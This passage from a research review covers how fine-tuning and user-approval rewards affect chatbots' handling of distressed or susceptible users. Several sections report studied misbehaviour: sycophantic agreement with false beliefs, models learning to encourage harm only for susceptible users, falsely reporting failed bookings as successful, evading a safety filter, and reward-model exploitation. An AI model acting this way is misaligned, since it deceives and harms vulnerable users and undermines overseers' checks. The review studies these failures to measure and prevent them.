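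In another comparison, Fu and colleagues varied the number of different answers and kept the prompt the same. They saved 64 of the student's answers to one problem and trained on 1, 4, 16 or all 64, repeating the smaller sets to fill each batch. Accuracy rose with the number of different answers, as the theory of example weights predicts.

Unlike GRPO, distillation also works when the student always fails. One training problem was so hard that the student never solved it in 300 steps, yet training on it helped about as much as training on an easy problem. By the same logic, a teacher that handles distressed or confused users well could train an assistant that does not yet succeed with any of them.

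Fu and colleagues found that the prompt's subject hardly mattered either. Training on general chat messages, or on a nearly empty prompt, brought the student to within about a point of the result from training on the full set of mathematics problems. This doesn't show that an assistant can learn to handle any customer from conversations with cooperative ones. A student reasoning about mathematics writes nearly all of the text itself, so it can reach many kinds of position from almost any starting point. In a conversation, the customer writes part of the text, so the assistant can't reach the position that follows "I want to res" unless someone sends that message.

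Fu and colleagues measured coverage against the positions that the complete training set reaches. If a developer's complete set contains only cooperative customers, a few varied prompts could cover all of it and still include no upset customers.

The booking experiment suggests that a developer who already has about 1,300 cooperative conversations would gain much more from adding a couple of hundred from a missing state than from adding a couple of hundred more cooperative ones. Volume still seems to matter within a state that takes many forms, since the score for incomplete messages kept rising when their number doubled. The developer should choose the new conversations by what users do in them and then check each state separately, because neither the size of the dataset nor the diversity of its users shows which states are missing.

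## Experiments on training for warmth and for user approval

The models in the booking experiment almost never succeeded before fine-tuning, so they had little room to get worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five already capable chatbots to sound warmer. They gave each chatbot the same questions before and after fine-tuning, sometimes adding a sentence about the user's mood. The training made the chatbots less accurate, and the loss was largest when users said they were sad.

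### Warmer replies to the same users

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues picked 1,617 conversations, spread evenly over factual, technical, creative and other kinds of request. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies and left the users' messages unchanged. The new replies were more empathetic, informal and validating, but the researchers told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, for two passes through the data.

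The test had 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and question sets.

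The researchers then added a first-person sentence to each question. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals on the same messages.

| Added sentence | Extra errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference only | 5.24 |
| Emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |

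Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so sadness probably accounts for nearly all of the rise in the emotion row. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares the 11.9 points with a baseline of 6.8 and says the gap nearly doubled. With the published baseline of 7.43, the increase is 60%.

If sad users asked 1% of the questions, their extra loss would change the average rise only from 7.43 points to 7.47.

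Warmth training also increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct. When users added a wrong answer to their question ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. The difference was 12.1 points when users also added an emotional sentence. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model kindly corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

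### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- General ability: the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. For the other four, this makes a general loss of knowledge or reasoning unlikely. A developer who ran only these benchmarks would have missed the decline.
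- Weaker safeguards: warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Shorter replies: the warm models wrote 734 characters on average, compared with 877 for the originals. An extra 100 characters went with 0.32 points fewer errors, so length explains only about half a point. After adjusting for it, warmth training still added 6.99 points.
- Changes to the weights: three original models received the warmth instructions in a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Accuracy also tended to fall, though less and not as consistently, so the problem doesn't depend on fine-tuning alone.

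For the most important control, the researchers trained three of the models, the two largest open ones and GPT-4o, on the same conversations with replies in a cold tone. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition, and were always lower than the warm models'. If fine-tuning on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

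This control has some weaknesses. The cold replies were direct and concise as well as unemotional, so they may differ from the warm replies in more than warmth. A cold tone may also improve accuracy, which would hide any damage from the training itself. For GPT-4o, the researchers had to use a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) for the cold version, so a difference between the two versions could also come from the learning rate.

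### The missing neutral control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the study needed a neutral control trained on the same conversations with the original replies. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on original or warm replies. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three question sets both studies used.

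| Model | TriviaQA: original replies | TriviaQA: warm | TruthfulQA: original replies | TruthfulQA: warm | MedQA: original replies | MedQA: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2 | −6 | −9 | −9 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −14 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10 | −9 |

The average loss on plain questions is 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. For these small models, most of the decline seems to come from training on ShareGPT, whatever the tone of the replies. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between the long chats in training and the short factual questions in the test.

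That explanation doesn't account for the larger models, which kept their accuracy after cold training on the same kind of data. Both results could be right if small models are easier to damage. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't run the cold control on their two smallest models, one of which was the Llama model whose MMLU score fell. Shi and colleagues also trained on almost ten times as many conversations.

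The studies also scored answers differently. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o grade free-text answers. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) avoided multiple-choice safety tests because warmth training makes models worse at following the answer format. Some of the losses in the table may therefore come from changes in how models format their answers, as in the Greek experiments.

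*emergent sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares neutral, warm and cold training. Its author had GPT-4o write new answers to 2,500 ShareGPT questions and made warm and cold versions of them. In scripted conversations with an increasingly deluded user, the warm model did worse than the neutral one and the cold model did better. So tone had an effect beyond that of fine-tuning itself, and cold training wasn't a neutral baseline. The evidence is modest because the test used only nine scripts and the author found the transcripts "more similar than different".

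The author also had trouble reproducing the original sycophancy result. Adding a user's wrong answer improved the model's answers about as often as it worsened them. However, the author did not have the original code or data and says the replication may be at fault.

Neither control explains why accuracy falls further when users are sad. Shi and colleagues tested emotional messages only on original models and on models trained on a different dataset, so we don't know whether a model trained on the original ShareGPT replies would also lose more accuracy with sad users.

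### Were sad users missing from the data?

The warmth study doesn't establish that a shortage of sad users in the training data caused the drop in accuracy. Accuracy also fell on plain questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues never varied the mix of users' emotional states. Warm and cold training used the same users' messages, with the same share of sad users, so a shortage of them can't by itself explain why only warm training consistently reduced accuracy.

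It could still have contributed, because a model that learns a warm tone mostly from calm users may use the same tone with sad ones, and its sympathy may lead it to agree with their mistakes. To test this, researchers could add sad users to the warm dataset, with replies that are kind but correct the user's mistakes, and see whether the gap between 7.43 and 11.9 points closes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on such replies, for example from skilled therapists, but did not try it.

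Shi and colleagues' other dataset comes closer to this test. It has 4,803 examples from sources similar to the test questions, and 17% of them are requests for emotional support. After training on warm replies to these examples, the Llama model lost 1 point on arithmetic and nothing on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA or MedQA. But honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. That test has only 125 questions, so each change has a standard error of roughly 6 points.

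Shi and colleagues then added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions. The original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. After warmth training on the new dataset, the added sentences lowered accuracy only from 53% to 49%, so in this case fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to emotional wording. The same training didn't help on TriviaQA, where emotional sentences lowered accuracy by 4 points before training and 5 points after.

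Cheung and Yang applied the warm rewriting to ShareGPT conversations and fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the result. Two of the four then complied with harmful requests more often than the original models, unlike the models in the earlier study. For another dataset, Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the replies to be warm and calming. After training on this dataset, all four models complied with harmful requests less often than the originals.

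Cheung and Yang suggest that with ordinary users, a warm reply is nearly always also a compliant one, so the model learns warmth and compliance together. Difficult users provide examples of replies that are warm but keep to limits. If so, leaving difficult users out of the training data causes harm, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the users from that of the replies, because the successful version changed both. They also trained on rewritten user messages with the original replies, which recovered much of the safety but little of the warmth. However, they had no version with the original messages and original replies to compare it with.

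The scoring may also favour their method, because a program counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a calming reply may include without refusing. On direct harmful requests, the method's advantage over ordinary warmth training was significant for only one of the four models after correction for multiple comparisons.

### When users reward the wrong reply

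In the warmth experiments, the researchers chose the replies that the models had to imitate. A model trained on user approval can instead discover replies that users like but that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. Training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until approval stopped rising.

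In one setting, simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot that they felt tempted to do something harmful. When all of them approved of encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. The researchers then made most users independent people who approved of sound advice. The rest depended heavily on the chatbot, were easily swayed and still approved of encouragement. Even when these susceptible users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while it treated the others appropriately. It did so even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

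Susceptibility is more like a fixed trait than a temporary state such as distress, but the model's only input is text. It could learn to detect signs of distress in the same way if distressed users rewarded harmful replies.

An example with invented approval rates shows why such a small group is enough.

| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
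| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by treating them differently. The size of the susceptible group affects how quickly training reaches this solution, but not which solution scores highest. In the single-parameter toy problem, the model served the rare group poorly because it had to treat everyone alike. Here the model can adapt to the rare group, but the reward trains it to do so in a harmful way.

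The average doesn't just hide the harm in this example. It counts the harm as an improvement of 1.2 points.

The usual remedies for a rare state would make this problem worse. If susceptible users made up 20% of the training conversations, the advantage of encouraging them would grow from 1.2 to 12 points. Worst-group training would also favour encouraging them, because doing so would raise the lowest approval rate in any group from 30% to 80%. As with bad example replies, adding more of these conversations reinforces the wrong behaviour until someone changes the reward.

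*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states more generally that, for a fixed reward, stronger optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing replies are over-represented among the original model's highest-scoring replies. For instance, if 20% of a model's replies to distressed users agree with a false belief but 50% of the top-scoring ones do, training towards the top scores will make agreement more common.

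Wrong rewards can also affect every user. In another setting from Williams and colleagues, a booking tool returned an error that the customer couldn't see. Simulated customers disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

### Tests and safeguards that fell short

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after this training, even when all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% did, the scores in the therapy setting were no different from the original model's. This makes sense if the tests contain none of the cues the model had learned to respond to. The model's written reasoning before each reply was no safeguard either, since the model usually used it to justify the harmful advice as good for the user.

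Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved. The safety examples added good behaviour in other situations, but susceptible users still rewarded encouragement.

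They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round, which comes closer to changing the reward. This often reduced the harm, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the model could still learn the behaviour from borderline cases it missed. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

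Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and we can't infer from these results how often a current commercial model, with more elaborate safety training, would learn the same behaviour.

### Simulated approval and real approval

One objection is that the researchers decided which simulated users would approve of harmful replies, so the model learned what they had built in. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their feedback isn't representative of real users and that one setting, in which users enjoy the result of a harmful choice, is unrealistic. They reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of users approve of harmful replies. Real people may approve of them because they want validation, because the damage comes later, or because they can't see what the chatbot has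 done. An experiment with real users would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful.

The 2% result is good evidence against the claim that susceptible users are too rare to matter, but weaker evidence against the claim that real feedback is too messy. The simulated susceptible users behaved consistently and left recognisable signs in their messages. Real users may seldom give ratings, and may approve of a harmful reply one day and object to it the next, which would make the pattern harder to learn.

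Real approval shows some of the same bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a test with live users, a small weight on the predicted reactions increased hearts by 9.7% and a larger weight by 28%. At the 0.1% rate, the larger increase would be roughly 3 extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

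Helpfulness and safety scores fell with both weights. The reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. The chatbot became more bubbly, and when the researchers optimised too strongly for the reward, it repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get heart reactions. These results support the assumption that rewarding approval can favour worse replies. But Han and colleagues don't report results for distressed or susceptible users, so the study doesn't show whether the chatbot learned to treat them differently. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a related case in which OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy.

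A model can also score well on predicted preference without pleasing users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot. A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In live use, however, engagement depth was 2.9% lower than for its predecessor. The developers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards they treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

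In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward centred on empathy. Its replies became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined.

Putting accuracy first in every conversation can fail users who need reassurance. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told them to prioritise accuracy. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven of them significantly more often withheld validation that the user's situation warranted, and about half of these new failures were severe. The experiment changed only the prompt, but training with a reward for accuracy alone could have the same effect if the reward gave no credit for reassurance when the user needed it.

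## Tests with simulated users and scripted crises

Tests of finished chatbots cover newer models and a wider range of users than the training experiments do. In some, a language model plays different users who bring the same task. In others, clinicians write messages from a person in crisis, and each chatbot answers the same messages. Without scores from before fine-tuning, the results can show which users a model serves badly, but not what training contributed to the weakness.

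### The same task with different users

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics tutoring, finance, customer service and travel. A language model, usually GPT-6 Luna, played each user by following a card that the assistant never saw. One card describes a customer who doubts their own memory, and another describes a patient who volunteers little information. In every domain except mathematics, all users with the same task continued from the same opening message and first reply, so any differences between their conversations arose later. A neutral user without a card provided a baseline.

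Averaged over the models, the gap between the best-served and worst-served kinds of user was 9.0 percentage points in customer service, 8.1 in coding, 7.0 in health, 3.1 in finance and 1.6 in mathematics. Travel has no comparable task score.

In customer service, the assistant had a written policy and a set of tools. To succeed, it had to look up the right records, make the right decision and end the case as the policy required. The table gives averages for the 14 models that Deng and colleagues analysed in most detail. The last column shows how well the assistant met a request specific to that kind of customer, such as explaining the rule behind a decision.

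| Simulated customer | Task completed | Customer's own request met |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 72.5% | – |
| Doubts their own memory | 73.2% | 37.1% |
| Gets frustrated when refused | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Asks several questions at once | 67.9% | 63.7% |
| Gives up early | 65.3% | – |
| Asks for reasons | 65.1% | 75.3% |

Frustration, the clearest user state in this set, made almost no difference to task completion. Customers who doubted themselves had the highest completion rate but by far the lowest score for their own request. They wanted the assistant to check a fact against their records, but it often accepted their correction and moved on. Which group a model serves worst therefore depends on what the evaluator measures.

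The assistants made roughly the same decisions for all these customers, but they ended more conversations wrongly with some of them. With the neutral customer, 1.3% of conversations failed only because of the ending, compared with 9.0% for customers who asked for reasons. In a typical failure, the assistant approved a request and carried it out, and the customer then asked why the problem had happened. The assistant replied that it couldn't see the cause and passed the case to a manager, although the policy called for closing it. This may matter little to a customer who already has what they asked for. But customers who gave up early left before the assistant had taken a callback number and alerted a manager, so their problem stayed unsolved.

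### How to read the largest gaps

GPT-6 Astra had the largest gap in customer service, succeeding in 94.7% of conversations with customers who doubted themselves and 72.0% of those with customers who asked for reasons. Its success rate with neutral customers was 87.9%, so about 7 points of the 22.7-point gap come from doing better with self-doubting customers than with neutral ones.

Deng and colleagues selected this pair because its gap was the largest. Eight kinds of customer and 20 models give 560 possible pairs, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate. Each of Astra's two scores comes from 132 conversations, so the difference has a standard error of about 4 points. Chance can't explain the 22.7-point gap, but repeating the test would probably produce a smaller one. In mathematics, the largest gap was 8.0 points, for Grok 4.6, with a 95% interval of −0.8 to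 16.9 after adjusting for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.5's 17-point gap on proofs is a difference of 5 problems out of 29.

The researchers also chose the customers and cases partly because a pilot with one model suggested that the customer's behaviour could change the outcome. They don't know how common such customers are, so a developer can't use the scores to estimate how much an average over real users would change.

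In the health tasks, the assistant played a doctor and scored points for covering the questions the case called for. All 20 assistants scored higher with well-informed, forthcoming patients than with private, hurried patients who knew little about medicine, by an average of 7.1 points (95% interval 6.4 to 7.8). The private patients had the same medical history and had to answer direct questions if they knew the answer, so the assistants could have asked for what the other patients volunteered.

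Differences in wording can matter more. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, simulated 500 conversations with an assistant that helps choose antidepressants. The assistant had to match what patients said to medical concepts. Its first choice was correct 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited health literacy. One patient might name a drug and its dose where another mentions "my morning pill for my nerves". As with "I want to res", some of this gap exists because the message leaves out information.

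In one of PersonaChatBench's finance tasks, a sceptical client challenged a recommendation without offering new facts, and the assistants withdrew 16 of the 17 answers that had initially matched the expert's. Astra was among those that gave way, yet it received full marks for meeting the client's needs. As in the experiments on user approval, measuring how well the assistant pleased the user did not reveal that its advice had got worse.

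### How much depends on the moment

Most of the cards in PersonaChatBench describe lasting habits. Harry and colleagues tried to measure how much people change from one situation to another. They collected 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's three posts from different forums. GPT-4o filled in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. About 74% of the variance in the scores came from differences between posts by the same person, and 26% came from differences between people.

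The 74% includes measurement error, which may be large. The researchers prepared the posts for GPT-4o in two ways, once with word counts based on dictionaries of emotional language and once with a language model that picked out psychological patterns. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 for the same characteristic in the same post, but 0.71 for the overall shape of a post's profile. The scores also varied between forums as psychologists would expect, with more neuroticism in posts on a forum about suicide. The posts therefore do reflect the author's situation, but the share that comes from the person's state alone is probably lower than 74%.

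Harry and colleagues also tested whether reward models score the same reply consistently for different users. GPT-4o answered 127 questions without information about the user. Three reward models then scored each answer with and without a description of the user. Describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised one model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered the other two models' scores by 1.08 and 1.12. Harry and colleagues conclude that a developer could accidentally train an assistant to favour or neglect vulnerable users, depending on which reward model the developer chooses.

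The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The two reward models that lowered the scores for distressed users lowered them about as much for ambitious, assertive users, by 1.11 and 1.02, so they may have been reacting to the presence of any description. A uniform shift in scores would not affect training, and the experiment used only one reply per question, so the results don't show whether the order of good and bad replies changed. A more useful test would give the reward models a good and a bad reply to the same distressed user and check which reply scores higher.

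### Scripted crises

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. They also revised and extended a model's draft list of criteria for a good reply to each conversation. Each list has about ten criteria, weighted by importance. Three language models judged whether the last reply in the conversation met each criterion, and their majority verdict agreed with individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

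The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. The table divides the criteria by type, and the best scores in different rows may come from different models.

| What the reply should do | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
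| Offer specific resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models seldom wrote anything harmful, but they were less reliable at giving active help. The usual safety test, which checks whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, would miss this weakness.

Rein and colleagues looked separately at conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the model missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinician had specified. In a random sample of 200 of the conversations with a missed step, the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5%, and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. If the sample is typical, the models offered no route to help in about 2% of the conversations in which they recognised the crisis (0.353 × 0.055). In about 6%, the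 final reply contained no such route. These results support a milder conclusion than that of Nix (2026), whose TIME article, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, described the research as showing that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

The best model met every criterion in 40.4% of its replies, and the median model in only 2.3%. But every list of criteria includes a safety disclaimer, because the drafting instructions required one, and most models rarely wrote disclaimers. The typical model therefore had little chance of full marks however well it did everything else. Longer replies also scored higher. The top-ranked model wrote a median of 747 words, more than twice as many as the typical model, and a rough adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh.

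Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, each containing one that the model had written and that failed a criterion, and another that met it. The models could usually identify the better reply when told the criterion, but usually preferred their own when they weren't. This pattern accounted for 85% of the lost marks, while cases in which a model couldn't tell the replies apart accounted for 4%. This suggests that the models apply a different standard from the clinicians', which would fit training on poor example replies or misleading rewards better than a simple lack of knowledge. But the result concerns preferences between finished replies, and it doesn't show why a model wrote the original one.

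All the users in DistressBench are in crisis, so the test can't compare them with calm users. One commercial service returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations overall, but the rate varied by type of crisis. It was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated and 0.8% in conversations about planning suicide. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have passed all the empty replies.

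### An audit that looks for failures

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Another model then rated the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

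Chatbot behaviour was most concerning with users who had psychosis or mania and least concerning with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It was rated significantly better with psychologically healthy users who had the same six aims. Part of that difference may arise because the same reply can affect people differently. Praise for a bold business plan may do a healthy person no harm but encourage someone in a manic episode to spend their savings. A chatbot that gave both the same reply would still be failing the second person.

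The chatbot's behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on. To test whether earlier replies contributed, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were safer for at least five turns, though only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Like the bounds on compounding errors, this suggests that one bad reply can make another more likely.

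The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and a conversation ended early once they succeeded. The audit therefore shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does with real users. It tested models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, but it had also played the users. When GPT-5 played the users and did the rating, its average rose to 1.9, still better than the runner-up's 3.02 in the main audit.

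According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a larger test by the nonprofit Transluce, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations, also found that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related creative writing when the user's distress should have been apparent. Because the distress comes with an ordinary request for writing help, a model can complete the request out of habit when the user needs a different response.

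### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 user simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding as high as 77.8% of the time.

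The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and to accuse the assistant less often when things went wrong. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user, about as much as the largest average gap between kinds of user in PersonaChatBench. Simulated scores were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them. The simulators were least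 accurate at representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Other checks were more favourable. In the clinical audit, 27 clinicians rated the simulated conversations 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. In PersonaChatBench, an automatic check of five domains found that users had kept to their cards and to the facts in 95.7% of conversations. These findings are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' results because the checks address narrower questions. Each message from a simulator can be plausible even if the simulator is polite far more often than real customers are.

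The comparison with people also has weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues' participants were acting out an assigned problem and had nothing at stake, so they may have been calmer than real customers. They also considered the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program had marked as failures.

Comparing two simulated users' scores is more trustworthy than relying on either score alone, because errors that affect both users equally cancel out, though errors that affect only one remain. If simulated frustrated customers are milder than real ones, the true effect of frustration may be larger than the effect measured in PersonaChatBench. The clinical audit probably overestimates how often chatbots fail, since its users were trying to make them fail.

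Better instructions may not be enough to fix the simulators. Zhou and colleagues told one to behave more like the people in their study. Some features improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the assistants still rank in the same order.

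### The worst of several attempts

A chatbot may answer the same distressed message well nine times and badly the tenth. Worst-of-k scoring reveals such lapses by having the model answer each message k times, keeping only the lowest score for each message, and averaging these scores over all messages. Pass@k, by contrast, depends on the best attempt.

Suppose a model answers one message five times and scores 85, 80, 80, 75 and 30. Its average is 70, and its worst-of-5 score is 30. For worst-of-2, the evaluator can take the lower score in each of the ten possible pairs of attempts. The lower score is 30 in four pairs, 75 in three and 80 in three, so the result is

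(4 × 30 + 3 × 75 + 3 × 80) / 10 = 58.5.

A steadier model that scored 70 every time would have the same average, but its worst-of-2 and worst-of-5 scores would also be 70.

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, worst-of-k is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. We can't calculate it from the average success rate alone. Astra succeeded 72.0% of the time with customers who asked for reasons. If it had a 72% chance of success on every task, it would succeed eight times out of eight on only 0.72⁸, or about 7%, of the tasks. If it always succeeded on 72% of the tasks and always failed on the rest, its worst-of-8 score would be 72%. PersonaChatBench can't distinguish these cases, because each model had only one conversation per task with each of these customers.

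DistressBench ran every conversation three times, but its main results are averages, which don't show how much the runs differed. In the clinical audit, about a quarter of the variance in ratings came from differences between runs with the same chatbot and the same kind of user. Some of that variation came from the simulated user, whose messages also changed from run to run.

Worst-of-k is sensitive to scoring mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good replies, a model that gives 16 good replies has a 28% chance of failing at least once. The measure also misses consistent weaknesses. A model that scores 30 on every reply to distressed users has a worst-of-k score of 30 for them, the same as its average. Like any other average, worst-of-k needs to be broken down by user state.

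### Requests that arrive in pieces

Another test splits a request across several messages. A customer might write "I need a train", then "for two people", then "on Friday" and finally "before noon". The evaluator compares the result with what the assistant does when all four details come in one message. The assistant has the same information by the end, so missing details can't explain a lower score for the split request.

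*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them each request either all at once or in pieces. Performance fell by 39% on average when the request came in pieces. The models' better attempts became only slightly worse, but the gap between their better and worse attempts grew sharply. Models often guessed the missing details too early and then kept building on a wrong guess. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the drop may have changed.

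The newer models in DistressBench also scored lower when the user sent several messages (68.5%) than when the user sent only one (74.2%). However, the longer conversations described different crises and had different criteria, so the gap may have nothing to do with whether the information came in one message or several. Ordinary tests with simulated users may also understate the problem, because simulators tend to put more details into each message than people do.

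## Records from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots can estimate from their own records how many of their users are in distress. Tests with simulated users can show how a chatbot responds to such people, but not how common they are. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT, along with scores for its default model before and after an update meant to help users in distress.

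### How rare the states are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates for users active in a given week and for ChatGPT messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

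In the middle row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users, so the same shares would now be at least 700,000 and 1.5 million people.

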